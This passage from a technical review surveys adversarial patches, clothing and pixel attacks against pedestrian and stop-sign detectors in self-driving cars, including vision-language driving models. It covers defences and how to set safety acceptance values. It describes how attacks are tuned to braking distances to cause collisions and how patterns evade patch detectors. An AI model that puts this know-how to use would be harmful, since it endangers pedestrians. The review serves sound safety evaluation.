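Lowering the threshold to 0.1 nearly halves RT-DETRv2's loss, but YOLO11s still loses two thirds of the people. YOLO-World has the lowest loss rate of the six detectors in the main results, but at 0.1 it loses 11.1%, compared with 3.6% for Grounding DINO Base. The comparison checks whether any reported box fits the person, so it does not measure how many false alarms a threshold of 0.1 would cause.

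### Whole-image attacks

Attacks that alter every pixel can reduce detection accuracy to almost zero. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked six detectors on 1,000 driving images from BDD100K. They ran PGD for 40 steps and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16/255. Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 30.2% to 0.18%, and RetinaNet's from 28.7% to 0.01%. The mAP of the most resistant detector, a Faster R-CNN with a Swin transformer as its backbone (the part of the network that extracts visual patterns), fell from 31.8% to 1.5%.

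Attacks designed on one detector also worked on others, especially those with the same backbone. Images designed to fool RetinaNet cut Faster R-CNN's score to 0.34% when both used the ResNet-50 backbone. Images designed on the Swin version left the ResNet-50 version at 18.4%. Many developers start from a public backbone, and an attacker who does the same may not need the weights of the car's detector.

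DetecBench, the object-detection part of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), is a much larger survey that looked for features that predict resistance. It covers 61 detectors and 4,087 evaluations, some of them under ordinary disturbances such as fog and blur. For the attacks, it used PGD and the closely related basic iterative method, and took each detector's lowest mAP. Its main analysis uses COCO.

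Accuracy on clean images was at best weakly related to accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy was a good predictor of performance under ordinary disturbances, but that performance did not predict resistance to attack either. Larger models did only moderately better. Several designs, including MM Grounding DINO and RTMDet, combined good clean accuracy with relative resistance to attack, but only with large backbones.

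DetecBench compares detectors, so it limited its attacks to 20 steps and used general methods that work on every design. Attacks made for a particular detector could lower the scores further. A developer can use the survey to choose which detectors to test, but not as a substitute for testing them.

### Patches and clothing designed for pedestrians

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* presents TriPatch, an attack that simultaneously lowers the person score, pushes boxes away from the person and disrupts duplicate removal, and tests it on eight detectors. The study treats each detector's own boxes on clean images as the correct answer, so mAP starts at 100%. On INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, patches designed on the detector under test reduced mAP to 0.9% for YOLOv2, 7.4% for YOLOv8, 7.0% for YOLOv9 and 28.4% for Faster R-CNN. Across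 all 64 pairings of a design detector with a target detector, mAP stayed below 45%.

The printed version was 24 centimetres square, and volunteers wore it 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera. That distance is realistic for a doorway camera, but the test gives little evidence about detection from a car that needs 20 metres or more to stop.

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) covered about 85% of the body with a repeating pattern designed for roadside cameras that look down on people, and tested it at longer range. In rendered images, YOLOv2 missed 89.7% of people in the patterned clothes and 13.3% in plain grey ones. They then printed the clothes and filmed people wearing them with cameras mounted 3 and 5 metres up. YOLOv5n, a small detector, found everyone in ordinary clothes. Among people wearing the pattern, it found 8.7% of those standing still, 15.8% of those running and 35.6%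 of those walking. Swinging arms and legs break up the pattern and expose parts of the body it does not cover, so a test with a standing volunteer would overstate how often the detector misses somebody walking over a crossing.

The weather results come from a simulator, with people 8 to 12 metres away and the camera tilted down by 60 degrees. Huang and colleagues tried five patterns, each designed on a different detector.

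| Conditions | Missed without a pattern | Missed with a pattern (range over five) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 5.6% | 29.2–45.8% |
| Hard rain | 6.9% | 20.8–43.1% |
| Foggy rain | 13.9% | 56.9–79.2% |
| Fog | 26.4% | 55.6–79.2% |
| Clear night | 30.6% | 54.2–79.2% |

Fog and darkness make people harder to detect even without an attack, and an adversarial pattern makes them harder still. The strongest pattern in foggy rain raised the miss rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 40 on a sunny day. An evaluator who tests only in sunshine could badly underestimate the loss in fog.

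Studies disagree on how distance affects the attacks. In photographs that Zheng and colleagues took from 3 to 9 metres away, patches weakened as people moved farther off. Huang and colleagues filmed a person walking from 5 to 30 metres away, and the older YOLO detectors mostly scored the person below 0.5 throughout. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR performed better close up and failed more often at medium and long range. The size of the pattern may explain the difference between the studies, because a small square loses its detail with distance, whereas clothing still covers most of a person whose score is already falling. The longer range matters more for a car, although nobody in these tests filmed from one.

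A pattern that works on one detector may do nothing to another. In the October comparison, 41 of the photographs show people in T-shirts with patterns designed against older detectors. All six detectors found all of these people until Liang and colleagues added a new patch. The clothes that Huang and colleagues designed against YOLOv2 had a mixed effect on newer models, with recall of 63.8% for YOLOv8n, 67.1% for YOLOv10n and 92.4% for YOLOv12n. A jacket with an existing pattern can therefore have no effect on the car under test, but testers have to check this for each new detector and pattern.

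### What defences recover under fixed attacks

A fixed attack is designed against the undefended detector and does not change when the defence is added. Zheng and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, with 94 patches from 13 attack methods on 11 detectors. Without a defence, AP for people averaged 30.7%. The table shows nine defences that find or weaken a patch before the detector processes the image. The lowest AP is the worst result across all detectors and attacks.

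| Defence | Average AP | Lowest AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% | 0.46 s |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% | 0.83 s |
| Adyolo | 63.1% | 26.6% | 0.06 s |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% | 12 s |

The best three defences more than double the average, but a camera taking 30 images a second leaves only 0.033 seconds to process each one. SAC, the fastest, needed 0.044 seconds on the researchers' hardware. A car would need faster hardware or would have to apply the defence to only some images.

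Defences also work less well against patterns unlike those in their training data. Two attacks produce natural-looking patches, such as one resembling a dog. These attacks are weaker, leaving AP at 71% to 73% without a defence, but NAPGuard adds only 3 to 8 points and DIFFender lowers AP by 6 points in one case. Under the AdvCloak attack, AP with SAC was 4.2%. Retraining SAC on a large, varied set of patches that did not include AdvCloak raised this to 71.3%, but the same retraining raised AP with Adyolo only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

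A defence with a good average detection rate can still miss a particular attack almost every time. In a test by Huang and colleagues, NAPGuard flagged T-SEA patches in 378 of 525 real photographs, but it flagged the team's own clothing only once. The team had designed the seams between repeats of the clothing's pattern to avoid the sharp edges that such defences use to detect patches.

### What remains under adaptive attacks

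Most of these gains shrink when the attacker designs the pattern with the defence in place, although PAD held up in the tests by Zheng and colleagues described earlier. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* shows that the problem extends to printed clothing, where one outfit defeats several defences.

Adversarial training takes a different route. The developer attacks the detector during training and teaches it to give the correct output anyway:

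θ* = arg min E [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all δ within the budget

Here θ stands for the weights, and the other symbols are as before. The finished detector has no separate filter for an attacker to bypass, so a white-box attack on the detector also attacks the defence.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest result against adversarial clothing. Its training method places a patch at a random position on every object in each image, divides the patch into squares and keeps the half of the squares where the gradient is largest. It also adds a faint change of up to 4/255 across the whole image. Training on patches alone gave poor protection against patterned clothing, and doubling the patch size made the detector less robust because the patch covered too much of the object. Training with both left Faster R-CNN with an AP of 60.2% under one adaptive clothing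 attack, 29.7 points above the best earlier defence, and 56.4% under another.

*IPG* (2025) shows the gap between fixed and new attacks on a trained detector. The detector performed very well against the patches used in its training, but when the researchers designed new patches against it, the attack success rate was only about 35% lower than for the original detector. A developer who reported the first result would be measuring the detector's memorization of its training patches.

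Protection also weakens when the type of attack changes. A detector in *AdROD* that was trained against patches on people did noticeably worse when the attack was a semi-transparent mask over a stop sign. On Pascal VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs, *LipSSD* combined adversarial training with its limit on output changes and scored up to 15 mAP points higher on unfamiliar attacks than adversarial training alone.

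### The price on clean images

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on clean images. *IPG* used equal numbers of clean and attacked images to prevent this, but clean accuracy still fell. In *LipSSD*, a single training setting controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, though on the driving benchmark KITTI the detector became more robust and kept most of its clean performance. Filters can also introduce errors. In the photographs of printed patches, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them from the image.

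Even a small loss matters, because it affects every pedestrian the car meets. Suppose a defence cuts the attacked miss rate from 80% to 40% but raises the clean miss rate from 5% to 7%. If a share p of pedestrians wear the pattern, the defence reduces the total number of misses only when

0.40p > 0.02(1 − p)

which gives p > 4.8%, or about one pedestrian in 21. If the pattern is rarer than that, the car misses more people with the defence than without it. A developer may still want protection against a deliberate attacker, but has to justify the extra misses among everyone else. The clean miss rate therefore needs its own limit.

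### Why the figures do not form a ranking

Three studies tested Faster R-CNN against T-SEA patches. The TriPatch study reports an mAP of 31.2%, Zheng and colleagues report an AP of 43.7%, and Cao and colleagues, whose patches came from YOLO v2, report an mAP of 53.4%. A reader could mistake these for results from three detectors that differ greatly in robustness, although the detector design and the attack have the same names in all three studies.

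The studies differ in their images, the detector used to design the patch, and what counts as the correct answer. The choice of attack can affect the results even more. In the TriPatch comparison, YOLOv5's mAP was 53.7% under the weakest attack and 6.2% under the strongest. The required overlap (IoU) also has a large effect on some models. When Liang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, Qwen3-VL-2B's conditional rate rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, while InternVL3-2B's rose only from 57.7% to 62.8%.

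Readers also cannot convert one measure into another. An AP of 60% under attack does not mean the detector misses 40% of pedestrians. Readers can compare detectors only using results from the same study, with the same images, attack effort and counting rule. Even then, a detector may look better because the attack was less suited to it.

### The prospects of meeting a strict limit

If a developer wanted a detector that misses at most 5% of pedestrians wearing an adversarial patch, every model in the October comparison would fail on the Waymo scenes even without the patch. The best of them, Grounding DINO Base, missed 9.3% of people with no patch present. Counting only pedestrians within braking distance would probably lower the miss rate without a patch, because many misses involve small, distant people. None of these studies reports the miss rate under attack for that group, so the developer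 has to measure it.

The results suggest that testers should plan for an undefended conventional detector to lose more than half its performance under a white-box patch. YOLO-World shows that a much smaller loss is possible, but a tester who measures one should first try a stronger attack and check for the faults described earlier. Adversarial training can preserve a useful part of the performance against adversarial clothing, but the best published AP is still below 61%, so even that detector is unlikely to miss only a few pedestrians in a hundred. A strict single-frame limit would therefore probably reject most current detectors. Whether the car as a whole would also fail depends on how the misses are spread over the frames of an encounter.

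## From missed frames to a missed pedestrian

One missed frame rarely matters to a car that takes 30 images a second. For the car to hit a pedestrian, the detector has to miss that person for long enough, at the wrong distance, without another sensor or safety function making up for it. How many misses the car can tolerate depends on its tracking, other sensors, planning and braking distance, so a miss rate under attack that is harmless in one car can be fatal in another.

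### Between the detector and the brakes

A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a track, a running estimate of one person's position and motion. It starts a track only after several detections, so that it ignores isolated false alarms, and deletes the track after a run of misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compares three settings. Apollo, Baidu's driving system, starts a track after 4 detections in a row and deletes it after 6 misses in a row. Autoware.AI uses 3 and 5, and a research tracker uses 4 and 40. At 30 frames a second, 6 misses last 0.2 seconds and 40 last 1.3 seconds. Keeping a track through more misses helps the car when the detector briefly loses a real person, but it also prolongs the car's reaction to a false alarm.

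Another sensor, such as LiDAR, may detect a person the camera has missed. If the camera misses the pedestrian in 5% of encounters, the LiDAR in 2%, and the two fail independently, a car that brakes for either sensor misses only 0.1%. Real systems may combine their sensors less safely. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, attacked only the cameras of two simulated driving agents. They measured a driving score that combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Continuous blurring cut one agent's score from 100 to 0.13, and blurring one frame in eleven, about twice a second, cut it to 36. The other agent has a safety controller, and its score fell only from 74 to 70 under the same intermittent attack. These results come from a single route, and some attacks raised the second agent's score to 100, so only the large differences are informative.

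A car that brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle will also brake for each sensor's false alarms. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, a 2025 study of LiDAR spoofing, mirrors made a real car running Autoware detect a phantom obstacle and brake so hard that a following vehicle would probably have hit it.

The planner decides whether to brake in response to a track. A cautious planner can slow the car at a crossing before the detector finds anyone, and many cars have a separate emergency braking function. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) criticises earlier attack research for leaving out such functions and the human driver, although its own tests concern lane keeping and following other vehicles.

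The detector must confirm a pedestrian while the car still has room to stop. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reaction and braking terms as Feifel and colleagues' formula, without its fixed 6 metres. At 30 miles per hour with a reaction time of one second, the car needs 25.8 metres to stop on dry asphalt (friction 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (friction 0.25). If the camera can first make out a pedestrian at 50 metres, the dry road leaves 24 metres, or about 54 frames, to confirm the detection. On the wet road, the car is already too close to stop in time.

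Setting an acceptance value for the detector requires a model of this whole chain, because the detector's miss rate does not by itself determine what the car does. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, a car approached an attacked stop sign at 35 miles per hour, with the same detector and attack in every run. With Apollo's tracker settings, the car overran the stop line in 20% of runs when it braked gently (3.4 m/s²) and in 0% when it braked hard (6 m/s²). With Autoware.AI's settings, the figures were 50% and 0%.

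### Four frames out of five

Suppose the tracker confirms a pedestrian who appears in at least 4 of 5 frames, which is the same as the crossing requirement of at most one miss in five. If the detector finds the pedestrian in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the chance of confirmation is

P = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

The first term covers five detections and the second covers the five ways of missing exactly one frame.

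| Detection rate per frame | Confirmed in one window of five frames |
|---|---|
| 95% | 97.7% |
| 80% | 73.7% |
| 60% | 33.7% |

The tracker reduces the effect of a small weakness in the detector but magnifies the effect of a large one. However, an encounter contains many windows, and one second of video holds six separate windows of five frames. If frames were independent, then at a detection rate of 60% the chance of failing in one window would be 0.663, and the chance of failing in all six would be 0.663⁶, or 8.5%. After two seconds it would be 0.7%. At a detection rate of 95%, the chance of failing for one second would be about 1 in 7.5 billion. Under that assumption, almost any detector would be good enough given a little time.

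### Misses that come together

Under attack, misses in consecutive frames are far from independent. At 30 miles per hour, the car moves 45 centimetres between frames, so a pedestrian 30 metres away looks only 1.5% larger in the next image. The jacket, the light and the detector's weights stay the same, so a pattern that defeats the detector in one frame will probably defeat it in the next.

A jacket might hide 5% of its wearers in every frame, perhaps because of their build or the way the cloth hangs, and never hide the others. The detection rate per frame would be 95%, as in the top row of the table above, but the car would never detect the pedestrian in 5% of encounters, however many frames it captured. The next table compares three detectors that all detect wearers in 95% of frames.

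| Frames the detector misses | Confirmed in one window | Never confirmed in six windows |
|---|---|---|
| A random 5% of all frames | 97.7% | about 1 in 7.5 billion |
| 41% of frames for one wearer in ten, 1% for everyone else | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Every frame for one wearer in twenty | 95.0% | 5.0% |

The per-frame rate cannot distinguish these detectors. A detector that finds people in a random 60% of frames would lose fewer of them after two seconds than the detector in the bottom row.

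A simulated crossing shows how long such runs can last. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) had a car approach at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crossed. An adversarial pattern on a bus shelter's advertising panel reduced the share of frames in which three vision-language driving models mentioned the pedestrian from 90–95% to 21–48%.

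The researchers took 8 to 12 frames per approach, half a second apart. In this test and a highway test, the models recommended the attacker's chosen action for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row. If ten frames failed independently at 73%, the highest rate at the crossing, the longest run would average only 4.8 frames. Six frames in a row cover about three seconds, in which the car travels 25 metres, more than the 22 metres it needs to stop according to Feifel and colleagues' formula.

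Fernandez and colleagues conclude that requiring agreement among three to five frames would not stop the attack. Their conclusion is convincing for frames half a second apart, but a tracker at 30 frames a second also uses the frames in between, which they did not sample. They report the models' recommendations but no collision data.

An evaluator therefore has to keep the frames of each encounter together and count the encounters in which the car reaches its stopping distance without a confirmed track. The track also has to last. Vassilev and colleagues require the average score of five detectors to reach 0.75 before the stopping distance and stay at or above that value, because a later drop could make the car release its brakes. In clear simulated weather, the detectors failed this test on an altered stop sign. Their average score was about 0.65 at 35 metres, fell to 0.15 at 32 metres and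 had recovered only to 0.40 at the stopping distance.

### Fooled detectors, obedient cars

Wang and colleagues were the first to compare how well physical attacks hide objects from a detector with how much they endanger the car. They printed stop signs for five published combinations of attack and detector, and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. For each of nine distance ranges, they measured how often the detector missed the sign. They then ran a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller, and deleted its stop-sign detections at those rates.

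Averaged over distance, the attacks succeeded in up to 71.2% of frames. Yet the car obeyed the sign in every run at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, because detection remained reliable at the distances where the car decides whether to brake. At 30 miles per hour, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack on YOLOv3 cut detection to 38.2% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, often enough for the tracker to keep tracking it.

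The attack also accounts for little of the 71.2% miss rate. That figure is YOLOv2's average over all nine ranges, and in the five ranges beyond 20 metres the detector never found an ordinary stop sign either. Its average miss rate for ordinary signs over all nine ranges is 66.4%, so the attack added less than five percentage points.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks for the vehicle. They trained the patterns only for distances between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector can find a sign. They also changed the mix of image sizes used in training. An object of height L at distance D appears s = f·L/D pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a car at constant speed v with a camera taking η frames a second, the number of frames per pixel of size is

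dF/ds = η·f·L / (v·s²)

Halving a sign's apparent size quadruples the number of frames in which it appears at that size, so the sign is small in most of the frames a car records. Earlier attacks gave every size equal weight. The two changes together raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points on average. Against YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour, the car went from obeying the sign in every run to overrunning the line in every run.

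The original result of no violations also has a weakness, because the simulation deleted detections at random within each distance range, which treats frames as independent. At a detection rate of 90.4%, the probability of six random misses in a row is less than one in a million. In the real video, the misses may have been clustered. Wang and colleagues filmed at least 400 frames per range, so a miss rate of 9.6% means at least 38 missed frames. If those were consecutive, Apollo's tracker would have dropped the sign.

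### Two pedestrians and a flower

A car can also stop when it should not. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians on the pavement. They counted an attack as successful only if the car stopped completely because it had detected a stop sign.

A single pedestrian, standing or walking, never made the car stop in ten runs. Two standing pedestrians, each wearing half of the picture, never made it stop either. When the two walked along with the car and stayed in view, it stopped in five runs out of ten. These were false stops, not cases where the car missed a person in its path.

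The result supports the argument that an attack has to last, but it is weaker evidence for the effect of the pattern itself. The ordinary camellia, without the hidden pattern, stopped the car in three runs out of ten, and two walkers in plain T-shirts stopped it in one. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference between five stops and three (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.65). More relevant to missed pedestrians, the driving agent reported pedestrians an average of 1.6 times per run when the two walkers wore the pattern, compared with 4.6 times when they wore plain T-shirts. Because the walkers stayed on the pavement, the test could not show whether the car would have braked for them.

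### When the hidden object is a person

The 2023 stop-sign study includes a smaller experiment with a pedestrian, in which the car performed much worse than in the stop-sign tests. Wang and colleagues took an existing adversarial T-shirt pattern, measured its effect on real video at different distances, and fed the results into the simulated car. They also tested a version redesigned for the vehicle. The table gives the share of ten runs in which the car hit the pedestrian, first with the original pattern and then with the redesigned one.

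| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% → 50% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 10% → 80% |
| 35 mph | 100% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 60% → 90% |

On average, the original pattern led to a collision in 47% of runs and the redesigned one in 82%. Speed matters because a faster car has to detect the pedestrian from farther away, where the pedestrian appears smaller and the detector misses more often. Against YOLOv5, the original pattern succeeded in 17% of frames at 10 to 15 metres and in 72% at 25 to 30 metres.

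Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of the 47% may be due to the detectors alone. The simulated car also relied on its camera, and the researchers suggest checking the camera against LiDAR but did not test this.

More recent physical tests do not establish whether a car will hit a pedestrian whom an attack has hidden from its detector. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* used model cars at 1 to 2 metres per second and measured steering. The evidence on collisions still comes mainly from simulation.

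### Do detector scores overstate the danger?

The best evidence on how attacks against detectors affect whole vehicles comes from production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four recent car models towards stop signs and speed-limit signs carrying patterns designed on other detectors. The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, and worked every time in the other two. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6%.

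Memory may explain part of this. Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least a minute after seeing it for one second. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to succeed on every stretch of road where the car could memorise it. If the success rates on m stretches are f₁ to f_m, the chance of hiding the sign is

f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

If an attack has an 80% chance of succeeding on each of five stretches, and the stretches are independent, it has a 33% chance of succeeding on all five. An attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once, and the chance of at least one success is 99.97%.

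This evidence applies poorly to pedestrians. A sign stays where the car first saw it, but a pedestrian moves, so the car cannot rely on a minute-old position. The attackers did not have the cars' model weights, and the cars drove at 5 miles per hour. Multiplying the success rates to get 33% also assumes that success on one stretch is independent of success on the next. If the same pattern tends to work along the whole road, the chance of hiding the sign is closer to 80% than to 33%.

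The other explanation is that the early attacks were not aimed at the vehicle. The redesigned stop signs and an attack on the planner both support this. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch optimised to cause collisions raised one driving model's collision rate on a recorded drive from 16.7% to 33.3%, while a random texture left it unchanged.

The second explanation fits the pedestrian results better. Even with the original T-shirt, which was not designed with a car's braking in mind, almost half of the simulated runs ended in a collision. The vehicle tests show that a score averaged over all distances is a poor guide to danger, but they do not justify assuming that the rest of the car will compensate for a weak detector.

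A developer who claims that the tracker, the other sensors or the planner compensates for missed detections has to attack the car as a whole, just as a tester has to attack a defended detector together with its defence. This requires a closed-loop test, in which the car's braking and steering change what its camera sees next. The tester trains the adversarial pattern for the distances at which the car decides to brake, and keeps real sequences of misses in their original order instead of deleting detections at random. Each test run needs a matching run with ordinary clothes, and the tests should cover the full range of speeds and road friction.

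Such tests can begin in software, then move to the car's own computer, and finally to the car itself. The *MetAdv* (2025) platform supports all three levels. On a test track, a dummy can wear the jacket.

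## Deriving the acceptance value

A developer derives an acceptance value by starting from the harm the car may cause and working down to what the detector must achieve. The car's speed and brakes determine how far away it must detect a pedestrian, and its tracker and other sensors determine how many missed detections it can tolerate before the pedestrian is that close. Three published cases use this method for ordinary driving. None includes an attacker, but a developer can extend the same reasoning to attacks.

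### The crossing: 50 metres and one miss in five

Gauerhof and colleagues assume a top speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking on a damp road, which slows the car by about 20 km/h each second. They conclude that the car needs around 50 metres to stop. At that distance, the detector must therefore identify everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it.

The stated braking rate does not give 50 metres. A speed of 60 km/h is 16.7 m/s, and losing 20 km/h per second is a deceleration b of 5.6 m/s², so the braking distance is

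v²/(2b) = 16.7² / (2 × 5.6) ≈ 25 m

The remaining 25 metres would give the car 1.5 seconds, or 45 frames, to confirm the detection and react. That is a sensible allowance, but Gauerhof and colleagues do not mention it. If they assumed gentler braking, at 10 km/h per second, the car would need all 50 metres to brake. An adversarial jacket that hides its wearer for one second at 50 metres is therefore harmless in the first case but not in the second.

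The detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame in five. Gauerhof and colleagues allow these misses because limited computing power may prevent the detector from finding everything in every frame, and because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. These are good reasons to tolerate isolated misses, but they do not establish the ratio of one in five. The detector must also place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position, a figure based on a judgement about the safety margin.

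The results from Gauerhof and colleagues show why different distances need separate limits. On clean images, the log-average miss rate for unobstructed pedestrians was 8.0% at a height of 100 to 200 pixels, 20.2% at 75 to 100 pixels and 46.8% at 50 to 75 pixels. Most people in the images were much closer than the 50 metres at which the car has to decide. They could not test the limit of one miss in five, because they had no system for running the detector on video and checking the sequence.

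### The stop sign: from misses per 1,000 miles to average precision

Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS, a method for assuring the safety of machine-learning components, with a detector for stop signs. They begin with the number of signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, which a developer could set by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing that number by the number of signs the car meets over the same distance gives the tolerated probability of missing any one sign. They give no figures for this step, but if the car may miss 0.01 signs per 1,000 miles and meets 50, for example, it may miss one sign in 5,000.

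The frame rate and the car's decision rule then determine how many frames must contain a detection, and the top speed and worst-case braking determine the distance. On this basis, Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They describe the reasoning but not the calculation, so readers cannot check whether 95% follows from the tolerated number of misses.

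They also limit false signs to fewer than 1% of frames and position errors to 1.2 metres. At 30 frames a second, the 1% limit would still allow a false stop sign about every three seconds, so it is safe only if the decision rule filters out isolated detections.

Finally, Paterson and colleagues combine the three requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This is the weakest step, because a detector could score 0.90 and still find fewer than 95% of signs at the setting the car uses. They acknowledge that the developer must show that a detector meeting the 0.90 limit also meets the three original requirements.

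The same limit of 0.90 applies in rain, fog and glare. The fog test increases the simulated density of the fog until the detector fails. In an illustrative graph, this happens at 0.5 on the simulation's scale. If the thickest fog in normal operation is below 0.5, the developer can claim that the detector is robust to fog.

An evaluator can treat an attack budget in the same way, by enlarging the patch until the miss rate exceeds the limit. However, comparing the result with real conditions is less reliable than it is for fog. Weather records show how thick fog gets, but an attacker who learns what patch size the detector tolerates can make a larger one.

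### SMIRK: requirements borrowed from earlier work

SMIRK is an open-source emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, designed it for country roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a camera-based detector decides whether it is a pedestrian. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the requirements:

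- The detector identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy.
- It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces at most 0.1% false positives per image.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses no pedestrian in more than one image.
- It places each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.

Borg and colleagues took most of these requirements from earlier work, including the crossing study, and then checked some of them in simulation. A number taken from another system can mean something different in the new one. For example, five frames last a sixth of a second at the crossing, where the camera takes 30 images a second, but half a second in SMIRK, which takes 10. A car travelling at 70 km/h covers almost 10 metres in half a second.

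Meeting one requirement also does not guarantee meeting the others. If a detector finds a pedestrian in 93% of frames and its misses are independent, only 95.8% of five-frame sequences contain at most one miss. Raising that share to 99% would require a detection rate of about 96.7% per frame.

| Number | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Crossing: decision at 50 m | Calculated from speed and braking, with 25 m unexplained |
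| Crossing: one miss in five frames, position within 50 cm | Judgement |
| Stop sign: 95% of frames within 80 m | Reasoning described without figures |
| Stop sign: mean average precision of 0.90 | Assumed, to be justified by the developer |
| Stop sign: fog density of 0.5 | Illustration |
| SMIRK: collision within four seconds | Taken from an earlier system and checked against braking distances |
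| SMIRK: 93% accuracy | Taken from an AMLAS example and checked in simulation |
| SMIRK: at most 7% missed | Modelled on an earlier study |
| SMIRK: 99% of five-frame sequences | Adapted from the crossing |

None of these numbers was set with an attacker in mind, and Borg and colleagues explicitly excluded security. They also assumed a driver who can brake when SMIRK misses someone, so the 7% limit depends on a safeguard that a driverless car lacks.

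### Adding attacked encounters

Let m₀ be the share of ordinary encounters in which the car reaches its stopping distance without having confirmed the pedestrian, and m_A the same share for attacked encounters. If a share a of all encounters is attacked, the car stays within a tolerated rate r when

(1 − a)·m₀ + a·m_A ≤ r

Solving for m_A gives the acceptance value per attacked encounter:

m_A ≤ [r − (1 − a)·m₀] / a

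The next table uses r = 0.0001 and m₀ = 0.00004. Both are illustrative.

| Share of encounters attacked (a) | Highest acceptable m_A |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 (one in 10,000) | 0.60 |
| 0.001 (one in 1,000) | 0.06 |
| 0.01 (one in 100) | 0.006 |

Each tenfold increase in the share of encounters that are attacked makes the limit ten times stricter. If that share is below about 6 in 100,000, a car passes even if it misses every attacked pedestrian.

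The tolerated rate r needs a derivation too. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind a BMW system that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. They calculate the rate of injuries from one kind of situation as

λ_injury = λ_s × p_b × p_c × p_i

Here λ_s is how often the situation occurs, p_b the probability that the car behaves dangerously in it, p_c the probability that this leads to a collision, and p_i the probability that the collision injures someone. For missed pedestrians, p_b is the total miss rate, so r is its highest tolerable value.

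Suppose a developer tolerates one injury at crossings per million hours, and the car has to stop for a pedestrian once every ten hours. If 20% of misses lead to a collision and 50% of collisions cause an injury, then r = 0.000001 / (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.0001. If the car has to stop for a pedestrian every hour instead, r falls to 0.00001. The ordinary miss rate in the example already exceeds that, so no level of performance under attack would be acceptable.

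The limit on m_A applies to the whole car, and other sensors can make the detector's own limit much looser. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes when at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors missed the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times, from which they estimate miss probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the car misses a pedestrian with probability

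p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Suppose the first sensor is a camera and a jacket always defeats its detector, so that p₁ = 1. The formula then gives 0.005, which is about 450 times the previous value but still within the limit of 0.006 that applies when one encounter in a hundred is attacked. This car could pass with a camera detector that misses every attacked pedestrian, provided the jacket does not affect the other two sensors and those two fail independently. A car with only a camera would need a detector that fails in at most 6 of 1,000 attacked encounters.

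### An attacker does not keep to a frequency

The main objection to the formula is that *a* is not a stable frequency. An attacker looks for a detector's weakness and chooses when to use it, whereas rain falls regardless of how well the detector copes with it. Cars of the same model usually run the same software, so a pattern that works on one will probably work on them all. Once somebody publishes the pattern, *a* can rise within days.

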